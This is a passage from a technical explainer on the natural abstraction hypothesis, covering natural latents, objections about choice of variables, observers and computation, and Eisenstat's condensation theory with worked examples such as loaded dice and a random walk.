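Chan and colleagues illustrated the problem with two particles that always lie on the same side of a marker. Suppose, for example, that both are about a metre to the left or both about a metre to the right, with equal odds, and that their positions, X1 and X2, have independent, normally distributed errors of about 10 cm. You can infer the side from either position almost with certainty, and the positions are independent given the side. The side is therefore an excellent natural latent, and it carries 1 bit of information.

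We can also describe the same particles by their centre of mass, M = (X1 + X2)/2, and their separation, D = X1 − X2. Physicists routinely use both descriptions, and this one loses no information, because X1 = M + D/2 and X2 = M − D/2. But D depends only on the difference between the two errors, and for normal errors of equal variance the difference is independent of the sum. M and D therefore share no information, so the only natural latent over them is a constant, and someone who sees only the separation learns nothing about the side.

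The translation theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both agents use the same observables, an assumption Wentworth and Lorell call crucial. If Alice divides the system into X1 and X2 while Bob divides it into M and D, Bob has no correlation between his variables to explain, so he can do without a latent. If he does, he has no latent from which to recover Alice's.

Wentworth replies that physics already divides the world up. Influences travel from place to place, so variables that blend the states of several distant patches of space make little sense, and no evolving creature's senses deliver data blended that way. People can still describe each single patch however they like, but this freedom is harmless because replacing X1 with any reversible relabelling of X1 leaves every mediation and redundancy error unchanged.

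Erik Jenner, one of Chan's co-authors, was tentatively sceptical. He thought it perfectly reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. Wentworth's reply covers this case if all the particles lie in one patch, since the new description only relabels the patch. It does not cover the Earth and the Moon, which would be an obvious choice of X1 and X2, but which astronomers often describe by their common centre of mass and their separation. Jenner also pointed out that local changes can add up to a non-local one. Swapping the contents of two neighbouring patches is a local change, but a long series of swaps can carry the contents of a patch any distance. A rule that permits local changes of variable must therefore limit how many can be combined, and nobody has proposed such a limit.

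### The same problem in quantum physics

The physicist C. Jess Riedel noticed a similar difficulty in his own field. A large quantum system evolves into a sum of components, called branches, each resembling an ordinary state of affairs, such as a detector that has or hasn't clicked. Physicists would like to identify the branches from the system's wavefunction alone, without first deciding which variables count as macroscopic.

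One approach, quantum Darwinism, relies on redundancy. According to *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2018), an object's surroundings hold many copies of the information about its state, so many observers can each learn the state from a different fragment without disturbing the object. Redundancy is measured by the number of separate fragments that each supply this information to within a small tolerance. Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition similarly requires each observable to be enough by itself to determine the latent.

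*Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction* (Riedel, 2016) showed, however, that redundancy alone does not single out the right quantities. In the Shor code, a scheme for protecting quantum information from errors, two quantities that cannot both have definite values can each have as many separate records as you like. Each record of one quantity then overlaps every record of the other, so with many records they must spread across the system. Riedel proved that quantities can conflict in this way only if their records overlap extensively. If no two records of one quantity together overlap all the records of another, then all the recorded quantities can have definite values at once, and they define a joint set of branches. Considering only quantities with at least three compact, well-separated records is enough to guarantee this.

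But someone has to say how compact, and Riedel had no explanation for the length scale in this result. He suggested, "poetically", the 20 cm or so of a human brain. *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!* (Riedel, 2025) reviews two newer proposals in which the difficulty persists. Both count elementary operations on a quantum state. Taylor and McCulloch look for branches that take few operations to tell apart but many to make interfere. Weingarten looks for the set of branches that best balances using few operations to produce each branch from empty space with having little uncertainty about which branch occurs. Neither proposal chooses preferred variables, and locality enters only because each elementary operation acts on neighbouring sites or a few sites at a time. Taylor and McCulloch's definition allows several incompatible sets of branches for the same wavefunction. Weingarten's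 always gives a single answer, but it contains a free parameter that seems to set a length scale.

The parallel partly supports Wentworth's reply. Locality rules out wildly blended variables, but it doesn't determine how large the parts should be. Their size also matters for natural latents, because two long runs of flips of a biased coin have a good natural latent but two single flips don't.

Locality also doesn't follow from quantum theory in its most abstract form. *Quantum Mereology* (2020) starts from a space of possible states, a law of motion and an initial state, and looks for the best way to divide the whole into subsystems. *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (2021) argues that the division is not unique even under additional conditions. This is a more serious problem for physicists trying to derive space than for the natural abstraction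 hypothesis, since people, animals and robots all have sense organs in space. But it does mean that the theorems apply only to minds that share certain things with us, including spatial locality.

### Harwood's argument from the observer

Alfred Harwood objects that minds share abstractions almost entirely because the minds are similar, rather than because of the structure of the world. In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), he asked when a failure to share abstractions would refute the hypothesis, and described four kinds of difference that its defenders could blame instead.

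The two systems may have different senses. One with a colour camera could form the concept "blue" while one with a black-and-white camera could not, and nobody would take this difference as evidence about the world. They may also be in different surroundings. The people of North Sentinel Island, who have almost no contact with outsiders, have had no reason to form the concept of a laptop.

The third difference is in the constraints on each system. Harwood imagined a game on a 6-by-6 board of pixels, each black or white. The player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. At the end, the player scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A program with unlimited memory can list what to do at each of the 36 pixels, but a program that must be short will do better to use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". Physical limits also affect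 which concepts a system can form, so a tarantula would have no good concept of Bulgaria even if it needed one.

The fourth factor is goals. A second player could have the same senses, board and limit on program length, but score points for white pixels on the outer rim and black ones in the middle 4 by 4 square. That player would learn "rim" and "middle" and have no use for "top half". Harwood concluded that if the hypothesis applies only to minds with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes dangerously close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical abstractions.

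Wentworth accepted only the condition about surroundings. He argued that different senses only raise the level of ability needed for convergence, since people can't see infrared or radio waves but found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. He rejected the conditions on constraints and goals outright. A failure to converge among capable minds with different goals and training would be "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. He added that the goals and training must reward fairly general abilities and that the system must acquire them. A narrower system would use only some of the natural abstractions, but it should still draw them from the same discrete set. Finding minds that used a continuum of different summaries would also count against the hypothesis.

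Wentworth argues that a mind has to use natural abstractions to reason correctly with little computation. It could reason correctly without abstractions by simulating everything in detail, but that takes an enormous amount of computation. Using a bad abstraction takes less computation but gives wrong answers.

This makes the hypothesis testable only if researchers can measure general ability without looking at a system's concepts. Otherwise they could dismiss any system with strange concepts as not general enough. Harwood had noticed something like this when people he talked to readily agreed with his counterexamples but didn't count them as evidence. He suggested trying to prove that an agent cannot achieve its goals unless it uses a particular set of abstractions. Alex Altair suggested showing that small changes in an agent's goals barely alter its abstractions, and that only extreme changes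 alter them a lot. Either result would answer the charge that the hypothesis is trivial.

The pixel game is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks. The board starts in a random configuration, and if each pixel is set independently, the pixels share no information. Their only natural latent is then a constant, so the hypothesis doesn't predict that players will converge on any concept of the board. The concept "top half" comes entirely from the scoring rule. The game does show that agents use some abstractions that are not natural in Wentworth's sense.

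One reader imagined both players in the same world, where each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves. The theory supports this. On a finished board, the colour of exactly 18 of the 36 pixels depends on which player made it, so an observer who doesn't know the player can work it out from any one of those 18. The player's identity is then a natural latent over those pixels, and anyone who wants to understand that latent has a reason to learn the player's goal. In this way, a concept that is at first useful only to one agent can become part of the environment for everyone else.

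Harwood's best example is the honeybee's concept of the dance that announces nectar about 40 metres away. People can learn this concept, but it took researchers years of study, and they did it only because they wanted to understand bees. Harwood is right that "naturally converge" is the wrong phrase when one mind has to work so hard to learn another's concept. The example is consistent with the claim that any general-purpose mind can learn a natural abstraction when it needs to, but it undermines the stronger claim that minds will share most of their abstractions by default.

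In a separate exchange, another researcher suggested to Wentworth that someone who cared about the position of one particular gas molecule would have no use for pressure. Wentworth replied that nobody gets to choose what is predictable. Because collisions amplify every error, an observer with ordinary instruments can predict that molecule's later position no better than the pressure, volume and temperature already allow. But he conceded that an observer with different senses might have different summaries. For a gas, more precise senses would make little difference. If the error in a prediction doubles at a steady rate, an instrument a thousand times more precise extends the prediction by only about ten doubling times. In systems without such chaos, finer senses could make much more of the detail worth tracking.

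Wentworth's remaining defence is that some goals reward broad knowledge. In a game where players learn the winning condition only near the end, they all benefit from gathering resources and information early, whatever the condition turns out to be. Minds that are similarly uncertain about their goals should learn many of the same abstractions and be able to learn the rest. This is plausible for people, but the argument lacks a measure of how much uncertainty is enough to produce this overlap.

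### Words are not concepts

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* that words get their meaning from their use in particular social practices, which he called language games. One critic of the natural abstraction hypothesis inferred that abstractions vary with these practices, so minds have no fixed set to converge on. For example, "family" means parents and children in some societies and a much wider group of relatives in others.

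The reply was that the hypothesis is about concepts, and that words and concepts don't match one to one. "Gentleman" once meant a man of noble birth and now usually means a well-mannered man. Both concepts still exist, and a modern reader can easily learn the older one.

This deals with changes of vocabulary, but the critic also said that the uses people have for language influence which concepts they form in the first place. Another participant thought that purposes determine concepts but that purposes overlap, because anything with concepts has had to survive in the same physical world. That would favour convergence on concepts like "food" and "cliff", but much less on concepts like "ownership", because ownership exists only when people follow certain rules. A newcomer to a society can discover its rules of ownership by watching people, but would have no reason to arrive at them alone.

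### Information that nobody can use

An earlier objection was that information can be present but out of reach, as in an encrypted file. Chan and colleagues' example makes this precise with a one-way permutation, a reversible scrambling rule that is easy to apply but infeasible to undo.

In a small example, s is a whole number from 1 to 100, and the rule is to multiply s twos together and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. If s is 10, the product is 1,024 and the remainder is 14. Each s gives a different remainder, so the remainder contains complete information about s. But the obvious way to get from 14 back to 10 is to try the possibilities one by one. If a prime with hundreds of digits replaces 101, the rule is still quick to apply, and much of cryptography relies on it being infeasible to reverse.

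Suppose that X1 and X2 are both copies of a secret number s. Alice's latent is s and Bob's is its scrambled form, f(s). Both are exact natural latents. The conditional entropy H(s | f(s)) is zero, so Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, as the translation theorem guarantees. Yet a researcher who could read f(s) in Bob's mind would have no practical way to work out s. Anyone with access to X1 could read s there, but that would not help them understand Bob's thoughts.

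Even if no mind with limited computing power would store its concepts in a form it can't use, concepts that take Bob little computation to use could still be infeasible for Alice to interpret. Bob might have a shortcut that she lacks, just as the owner of an encrypted file has the password.

A more promising repair is to build limits on computing power into the definitions. In the example, someone who knows f(s) but can't invert it would still learn a great deal about X2 by looking at X1. Bob's latent does not mediate for that person, so a theorem about limited reasoners could exclude it. Chan and colleagues mention existing work on a version of information theory with computational limits, but expect that adapting the results might require important changes. For example, the proof of the telephone theorem starts from the rule that passing a message on can't add information, but decrypting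 a message does add *usable* information. The objection therefore still applies to all the theorems in their present form, although it doesn't show that a computational version is impossible.

### Where is the number three?

A reader of Chan and colleagues saw a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor of a room and asked how "three" could be redundant information. A gear's speed can be worked out from any small patch of the gear, but the number of objects on the floor can't be worked out from any one of them.

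A different choice of observables helps a little. Suppose someone photographs the floor at nine o'clock and again at ten, and the number of objects on it doesn't change. Either photograph shows that number, so it is a redund over the two photographs. This accounts for the concept "how many things are on this floor", but not for the general concept of three, which applies equally to sweaters, wishes and sides of a triangle.

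This difficulty arises because the theory measures information by the reduction of uncertainty, and its agents are ideal reasoners who are never uncertain about mathematics. For them, the fact that three is prime has zero entropy, like any other constant, whereas the number of objects on a floor can vary. As with one-way permutations, the natural remedy would be a theory of reasoners with limited computing power.

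One of Harwood's critics offered the counting numbers as the most obvious natural abstractions of all. If that is right, the gap matters, because minds converge on some concepts that the mathematics of redundancy does not identify. "Agent" may be another such concept. Animals, companies and governments can all count as agents, so the concept doesn't belong to any one kind of physical thing. Chan and colleagues noted that many of the concepts alignment researchers most want to define, such as agency and modularity, seem closer to mathematics than to trees or gears. They hoped that such concepts would become ordinary natural abstractions wherever the world contains enough instances of them, as the Fibonacci sequence does in nature.

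One contributor to the discussion tried to distinguish the two kinds of concept by how often they recur. "Earthly tree" appears once in a full description of the world, as a summary of all the trees on Earth, while "market" is part of the descriptions of a shop, a country's economy and even some biological systems. Others replied that recurrence might just measure simplicity, since simple patterns recur more often. The contributor expected recurrence and simplicity to coincide in practice but thought they could differ, because a very elaborate mathematical concept might take as long to define as "tree". Neither criterion yet has a formal definition that connects it to natural latents.

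### Too many abstractions

An attempt to find a concept such as "human values" inside an AI system and direct the system towards it would fail if human values were not a natural abstraction. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, worried that it could also fail if people use that name for many natural abstractions. People describe one another in several ways, each with its own building blocks, and if any of the resulting versions of "human values" is natural, most of them probably are. They might even form a continuum. The structure of the world would then greatly narrow the choice of concept, but people would still have to choose their examples very carefully to identify the one they intended.

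He also doubted that learners would find all the abstractions available to them. A neural network that has found one way to solve a problem gains little by finding another, so the concept it learns may depend on its random starting point. Wentworth agreed that a learner that improves in small steps cannot find every useful concept. He calls a concept "natural" only if such learners converge on it, which is a stronger condition than being useful but a weaker one than being indispensable.

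*Reply To*, an answer to Steiner, proposes that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural the more strongly efficient learning algorithms favour it and the more simply it fits into efficient descriptions of the world. An AI system would probably use the most natural version of "human values". The essay's guess is that this version is the minimal latent of the versions that would be safe for a powerful system to pursue. One reader asked what anyone could do with such a minimal model. Another thought it would be a safe goal for an AI system, but gave no argument. A minimal latent may also not exist, because versions of a concept that mostly agree but sometimes differ can lack any exact common part, as the two noisy temperature sensors do.

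The theory of natural latents has a better answer to part of Steiner's worry. Any two natural latents over the same set of observables determine each other, so there can't be many different ones unless the choice of observables varies. A common reply is that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others, which suggests a way to rank them. The general concept of a tree summarises what billions of trees share, while the shape of one knot in one trunk matters only to things that touch or depict that knot. But this ranking wouldn't help much with "human values", because the competing versions all concern the same people and differ in which aspects of behaviour they group together. Steiner's objection therefore leads back to the question of how to divide the world into parts.

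### Three kinds of foundation

In *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (2025), Wentworth asked why "water bottle" seems like a natural concept but "left half of a water bottle" does not. He sorted the possible answers into three groups, and the objections apply differently to each.

The first kind of answer is a guarantee of translatability. An agent might favour certain concepts because other agents can understand them, or because they will still work after it has learned more. The translation theorem gives this kind of guarantee. The rotation of variables is a problem for it because the two agents must divide the world in the same way. One-way permutations are also a problem, because agents can't communicate using a function that nobody can compute. Harwood's argument is consistent with the theorem, which allows Bob any goals and any inner workings, but it limits where the theorem applies,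 since agents with different senses may have few observables in common.

Answers of the second kind rely on the structure of the environment, as in the example of the gas. Wentworth puts the telephone theorem in this group and hopes for a stronger result showing that information that travels far must take a form that splits into simple pieces. Locality is also a claim about the environment, so a successful theory of this kind might supply the shared division into parts that the translation theorem has to assume. The number three is harder to explain this way, because it doesn't travel from one place to another.

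The third kind concerns the structure of minds. Wentworth's sketch is about the interfaces through which one part of a neural network passes information to another. If the vast majority of the settings that make a network perform well used equivalent interfaces, different training runs would tend to arrive at them. He acknowledged that this might not be true. Most of Harwood's and Steiner's objections apply here, because they concern which available abstractions a mind will use. One reader was also pessimistic because people regroup their concepts to suit the context, while the interfaces inside a network may be fixed.

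Wentworth would ideally develop all three kinds and show that they pick out the same concepts. Agreement would be strong evidence because they start from such different premises, but the third kind is so far a conjecture. Another reader proposed adding a fourth, understandability. Two programs can behave identically even if one is full of disorganised, duplicated code and the other is neatly organised, and even a superintelligent programmer would find the second easier to reason about. Understandability would require an efficient translation, whereas a guarantee of translatability establishes only that a translation exists. An AI system might perform its tasks well without being understandable in this sense, so training for performance alone doesn't ensure that people could follow its reasoning.

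## Condensation: a theory for many concepts at once

A natural latent is a single variable, but a mind needs thousands of overlapping concepts. In *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025), AI alignment researcher Sam Eisenstat deals with a whole system of latents at once. He proves that if two agents each organise the same information well enough, they organise it in nearly the same way.

### Storage and retrieval

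Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, asked how short a record can be if the reader always decodes all of it. Abram Demski's exposition *Condensation* (2025) illustrates this with Alice, who keeps a diary of the birds at her feeder. If most are starlings, she can save ink by naming the species only when another bird comes. The most efficient codes blend all the entries together, so someone who only wants to know when a woodpecker last came has to decode the entire diary. Condensation instead counts how much someone has to read to answer a particular question.

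Demski imagines an information desk with a fixed list of questions that guests may ask. The answers are in notebooks, and tags on each notebook show which questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook with a tag that matches any of the guest's questions. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) compares this to a library's card catalogue, which lets a reader fetch only the relevant books. The system is judged only by the total length of the notebooks fetched, where shorter is better. Shelf space and the clerk's thinking don't count.

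The theory depends on guests being able to ask several questions at once. If they asked only one at a time, the best arrangement would be a separate notebook for each question, with shared material copied into each notebook that needs it. But under that arrangement, a guest who asked about both fluid mechanics and population dynamics would get two copies of the same introduction to differential equations, so it is better to put the introduction in its own notebook, tagged with both topics.

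### Latents and their scores

In the probabilistic version of the theory, observables replace questions and latents replace notebooks. Eisenstat calls the observables "given variables" because they can be any quantities the agents already care about, not just raw observations.

A latent variable model has one latent L_S for every non-empty set S of observables, and L_S contributes only to the observables in S. Most of these latents are usually constant. The latents that contribute to an observable must together determine its value. Unlike natural latents, the model must therefore also capture the information an observable doesn't share with the others, using latents that contribute to that observable alone.

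To answer a question about a set Q of observables, you read every latent that contributes to at least one of them. The simple score is the sum of their entropies. But anyone who reads a specific latent also reads the more general ones above it, so the specific one need not repeat what they contain, just as a text on fluid mechanics need not explain differential equations. The conditioned score allows for this:

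score(Q) = Σ H(L_S | every L_T whose set T contains all of S and more)

The sum covers every S that overlaps Q. The latents in it determine the observables in Q, so the score is at least H(X_Q), the joint entropy of those observables. The excess is the score minus H(X_Q). A condensation is perfect if the excess is zero for every Q, and ε-approximate if it is at most ε for every Q.

Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) has an example small enough to work out by hand. A coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random from that topic's two words: "cat" or "dog" for animals, "hammer" or "saw" for tools. The topic carries 1 bit, and each word adds another bit once you know the topic. The table gives the number of bits you would have to read under four arrangements (the first is added here, and the other three are Kirchner's).

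| | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One file for everything | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A separate file for each word | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| A topic file for all three words, plus one file each | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| A topic file for words 2 and 3 only, plus one file each | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Minimum (joint entropy) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The single file is as short as a record of all three words can be, but you have to read all 4 bits even if you only want one word. Separate files repeat the topic. In the fourth arrangement, the file for word 1 has to repeat the topic because the topic file doesn't contribute to that word. Only the third arrangement is a perfect condensation.

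The excess has two sources:

score(Q) − H(X_Q) = H(R_Q | X_Q) + D

R_Q is the set of all latents you read to answer the question. The conditional entropy is the information you read that wasn't part of the answer. D is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution of those latents and one in which each latent depends only on the more general ones above it. D is positive when two files repeat something that no more general file contains, as in the second and fourth arrangements.

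In a perfect condensation both terms are zero. Eisenstat shows that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

- Each observable alone determines every latent that contributes to it.
- The latents satisfy a Bayes net with an arrow from L_T to L_S whenever T contains all of S and more.

These are many-latent versions of redundancy and mediation.

*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives a more realistic example, in which 36 points in a plane form four clusters and the clusters form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones has no excess for a question about all 36, but answering a question about the last point requires reading everything. Storing the centres of the clusters, the centres of the groups and the shape that the clusters share as separate latents is much better. The remaining excess is the uncertainty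 about these latents given only the points in question, and it is small because even one point locates its cluster fairly well.

Demski points out that some observables have no good condensation. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent random strings of n bits and X3 marks the positions where they match. Any two of the strings are independent, so they share no information that a common latent could hold, yet any two determine the third. With a separate latent for each string, answering a question about all three takes 3n bits when 2n would be enough. Adding up the scores for the seven possible questions shows that every latent variable model has an excess of at least n/4 bits on at least one of them.

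### Why two condensations must match

Alice and Bob may divide the same information differently between a general latent and a more specific one, so Eisenstat's theorem compares groups of latents. Let C_S be the group of all latents that contribute to everything in S, namely L_S and the latents above it. If Alice and Bob have perfect condensations of the same observables, then for every S, Alice's C_S and Bob's C_S determine each other.

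The proof repeatedly applies the main theorem about natural latents, that every mediator determines every redund. Suppose S consists of X1, X2 and X3.

1. Everything in Bob's C_S contributes to X1, so X1 alone determines it. The same is true of X2 and X3.
2. Alice's latents that contribute to X1 determine X1, and therefore also Bob's C_S. So do her latents that contribute to X2.
3. By her Bayes net, these two collections of latents are independent given the latents that belong to both. The latents in both collections therefore mediate, and Bob's C_S is a redund, so Alice's latents that contribute to both X1 and X2 determine it.
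4. The same step with X3 shows that Alice's latents that contribute to all three observables determine Bob's C_S. Those latents are her C_S.

Swapping Alice and Bob gives the other direction.

Eisenstat's more general theorem covers imperfect condensations, and it lets you recover a latent from groups of observables when one is not enough. Suppose you can recover a variable Y, such as one of Bob's latents, from each of the groups Q1, …, Qk. Let W_j be all of Alice's latents that contribute to at least one observable in each of the first j groups. Repeating step 3 and keeping track of the errors gives

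H(Y | W_k) ≤ Σ H(Y | X_Qj) + Σ I(W_j−1; R_Qj | W_j)

The left side measures your remaining uncertainty about Y when you know only those of Alice's latents that contribute to every group. The first sum, over all k groups, is the error in recovering Y from the groups. The second sum, from j = 2 to k, measures how far Alice's latents are from satisfying her Bayes net.

### Three loaded dice

Eisenstat illustrates the theory with a collection of dice, each with an unknown bias and each rolled for a different set of observers. A small version needs only three dice and fifteen observers.

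The dice are red, green and blue. Each is loaded either high or low, with even odds. A die loaded high shows 4, 5 or 6 on 90% of rolls, and a die loaded low shows 1, 2 or 3 on 90% of rolls. Five observers each see a roll of the red die and a roll of the green one. Another five see red and blue, and the last five see green and blue. Every observer gets fresh rolls, so there are ten of each die. (In Eisenstat's version, an observer may see only the sum of two rolls, which reveals less.)

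Alice's latents are the three loadings, together with a private latent for each observer that records the rolls. The rolls are independent given the loadings, so her Bayes net holds exactly and D is zero. The excess is therefore just the remaining uncertainty about the dice that the observers in question saw:

| Question about | Dice involved | Excess in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One observer | 2 | 0.938 |
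| One group of five | 2 | 0.086 |
| Two groups | 3 | 0.089 |
| All fifteen observers | 3 | 0.008 |

Alice has an approximate condensation with ε = 0.089 if we treat each group of five as a single observable, but not if we treat each observer separately, because one roll leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about a die.

Suppose Bob has a latent Y that someone could recover from either the red-green group or the red-blue group, with an error of at most 0.043 bits each time. The loading of the red die is the only one of Alice's latents that contributes to both groups. By the inequality, the red loading leaves at most 0.086 bits of uncertainty about Y, so Y contains almost nothing except information about how the red die is loaded.

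Bob can't gain by encoding the dice differently either. He could store the red die's loading, the blue die's loading, and whether red and green have the same loading. These contain the same 3 bits as Alice's latents. But to answer a question about the green-blue group, he would also have to read the red loading to work out the green one. His excess for that question is 1.086 bits, against Alice's 0.086. The two encodings compress equally well, but Alice's has the better condensation score.

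### Comparison with natural latents

Gillen and Chiang work out when one theory's objects give you the other's. Suppose that Λ is a natural latent over X1, …, Xn and that its mediation and redundancy errors are each at most ε. Let Λ contribute to every observable, give each observable a private latent that is a copy of it, and leave all the other latents constant. Then for any question Q,

score(Q) = H(Λ) + Σ H(Xi | Λ) ≤ H(Λ) + H(X_Q | Λ) + ε = H(X_Q) + H(Λ | X_Q) + ε ≤ H(X_Q) + 2ε

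The first inequality uses mediation and the last uses redundancy. Every natural latent therefore gives a condensation with at most twice the error. The theorem that two natural latents over the same observables determine each other is also a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. No latent is more general than one that contributes to everything, so in this case C_S is the natural latent.

The other direction starts from an ε-approximate condensation and yields many natural latents. For any set of observables, the collection of all latents that contribute to at least two of them mediates between the observables with an error of at most ε. Seeing all but one of the observables leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the collection. Gillen and Chiang call this collection a weak natural latent, because each observable alone must be enough to determine an ordinary natural latent.

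For a pair of observables, "all but one" means one, so the collection is an ordinary natural latent. A larger set has an ordinary natural latent if nearly all the shared information is in latents that contribute to every member of the set. If the other latents add at most δ bits, the latents that contribute to the whole set mediate with an error of at most ε + nδ, where n is the number of observables.

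A perfect condensation therefore requires an exact natural latent for every pair of observables. Exact natural latents almost never occur, so perfect condensations are at least as rare, and only the approximate theory could apply to the real world.

The dice show what condensation adds. If we treat each group of five as one observable, the red loading is a good natural latent between the red-green and red-blue groups, and the green and blue loadings do the same for the other two pairs. But there is no good natural latent over all three groups. None of Alice's latents contributes to all of them, so the inequality limits the entropy of any variable Y to the sum of its three redundancy errors. Any variable that can be reliably determined from each of the three groups is therefore almost constant, and a constant explains none of the 0.917 bits that each pair of groups shares. The three loadings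 together do form a weak natural latent, but this treats the dice as one concept, whereas condensation keeps them separate and specifies which observers each one concerns.

If Bob's model explains why the red-green and red-blue groups go together, Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem already guarantees that he could work out how the red die is loaded. Condensation locates that information in the latents of his model that contribute to both groups. This would help someone trying to interpret a neural network with very many internal variables.

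Both theories assume that the agents start from the same observables. Condensation depends on this more, because the list of observables also defines what each latent contributes to. If one agent describes a pair of particles by their positions and the other by their centre of mass and separation, there is no reason to expect their latents to match.

In *Research reflections* (2025), Demski describes the mathematics as an extension of Wentworth's, although Eisenstat disagrees with Wentworth philosophically. According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world, and would prefer a theory of what agents have in common that doesn't assume this. But Demski notes that the theorems also give conditions under which there is one correct set of latents, so the disagreement doesn't yet change what the theory predicts.

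### Almost perfect condensation

One observer of the dice sees too little to determine the loadings, so the score penalises Alice for using concepts that are obviously the right ones. In 2026, Eisenstat proposed a more forgiving standard, which he calls almost perfect condensation. It sets a small whole number m and an error ε, and has three conditions:

- Size: the model has only a limited number of non-constant latents.
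- Reconstruction: any set of observables that includes more than m of those a latent contributes to leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about that latent.
- Markov: take any two collections of latents, each of which includes every latent above any of its members. Given the latents in both collections, the two share at most ε bits.

The individual dice observers satisfy these conditions with m = 4 and ε = 0.043. Any five observers who saw a given die leave at most 0.043 bits of uncertainty about its loading, and the Markov error is zero.

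How closely two such models must match depends on whether they are also well separated. A model is well separated, roughly, if for any two of its latents, at least one contributes to more than m observables that the other does not. Latents that contribute to only one observable are exempt. Alice's dice qualify, since five observers saw the red die but not the green one, and likewise for the other pairs. If both agents' models are almost perfect and well separated, their latents match one to one. If only Alice's is well separated, Bob's latents fall into groups, and each group matches one of hers. If neither is, each of one agent's latents is still determined by a small set of the other's. Eisenstat reports that theorems like these can be proved, though he has only outlined them so far.

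If the excess is low for every question, the new standard's reconstruction and Markov conditions hold, even with m = 0. The converse needs a stronger form of reconstruction. For example, the dice meet the new standard with an error of 0.043 bits, but a question about a single observer still has an excess of 0.938 bits.

### Limits of the theory

Eisenstat admits that his dice are artificial and that he would like examples that better show how the theory can be used to find interesting latents. He also regards several choices in the definition as somewhat arbitrary, such as using the same ε for every latent. Another weakness is that the reconstruction condition counts observables without considering how much they reveal together. Suppose a latent gives the approximate shape of a coloured region and each observable is the colour at one point. Twenty points close together reveal much less about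 the shape than twenty scattered ones, but the condition treats them alike. He suggests requiring that the points cover the region well. However, someone then has to decide what counts as covering it, and the theory doesn't yet explain why two agents would agree on this.

Demski raises a more basic concern, that condensation ignores how much computation is needed. A clerk who fetches a short notebook may need a million years to work out the answer from it, and the score would be no worse. The objection about encrypted concepts therefore applies here as much as it does to natural latents. He also finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial and hard to justify except by the results it makes possible. An alternative would be to count shelf space as well as retrieval in the score. If only shelf space mattered, the best arrangement would be to compress everything together. If only retrieval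 mattered and each guest's questions counted as one, the best arrangement would be to store a separate answer for every possible combination of questions. He hopes that a theory of abstraction might lie between these extremes, but nobody has worked one out.

The notebooks fit an algorithmic version of the theory, in which specific strings of bits replace random variables and length replaces entropy. This version has trouble with very simple data. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random string in which 70% of the bits are ones. A thousand such bits can be compressed to about 881. But no notebook can be shorter than one bit, so storing each bit in its own notebook takes a thousand bits, and adding a notebook that records the 70% saves nothing. Grouping the bits before compressing them would help with questions about whole groups, but answering a question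 about one bit would then require reading more. Demski suggests allowing symbols to have fractional lengths. Another proposal is for the most general latent to supply a probability distribution, which then determines the lengths of the others.

It is also unclear how often real data have a good condensation. Eisenstat's paper defines a good condensation but gives no algorithm for finding one. Kirchner computed scores for features of small language models but had not tested the theorem's prediction that two well-scoring models of the same data agree. Until someone tests this, the theory is better evidence about what agreement would require than about whether minds agree.

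The examples that trouble Eisenstat most have structure at every scale. A tree's overall shape and the shape of one branch are different concepts, but the observables you use to infer the branch's shape also help you infer the tree's. If the tree is much larger than the branch, you can leave the branch out and still infer the tree's overall shape. But when there are branches of every size in between, there is no clear point at which to separate one latent from the next. Physicists face a similar problem in the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets. Near a critical temperature, the grid forms large patches of aligned magnets that contain smaller patches, which contain even smaller ones.

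The simplest case is a random walk of 100 steps, each forward or back at random. Alice summarises the walk by storing the position after step 50, then a position near the middle of each half, and so on down to single steps. Since the two halves are independent given the position between them, her latents satisfy the Markov condition exactly. But Bob could store the position after step 48 first and the position after step 52 later. Those two positions determine the position after step 50 to within two steps, so it appears among his latents only as a fine detail. In general, a few of Bob's latents at about the same level or above nearly determine each of Alice's, and vice versa. They therefore agree on the rough course of the walk, but not on which positions belong to the outline and which are details.

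## Layers of abstraction

In condensation, one latent is above another if it contributes to all the same observables and at least one more. People usually speak of levels more loosely, putting cells above molecules, species above animals, and a logic circuit above the electrons in a chip. They also tend to agree on which level to work at. As *anatomy of a gear* points out, an engineer could model a gearbox atom by atom or as a single black box, but in practice models it as gears. There are several ways to define "above" precisely, and they sometimes give different orderings.

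### Repeating the step

In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis builds levels of abstraction by repeating one step. Given low-level variables L1, …, Ln, the step is to find high-level variables H that form a natural latent over them. H usually consists of several variables, so the step can be repeated on those. One of Ruthenis's examples goes from particles to atoms, cells, organisms and species. Another goes from a book's sentences to its plot and then, across many books, to a genre.

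The temperature sensors show how two such steps fit together. Suppose a building's heating is on or off with even odds. Each room's state (warm or cold) matches the heating 90% of the time, and each sensor matches its room 90% of the time. The state of a room explains what the sensors in that room share, and the heating explains what the rooms share. The heating doesn't fully explain what sensors in the same room share. Even if you know that it is on, two of them still share 0.091 bits of information because, for example, an open window makes both likely to report "cold".

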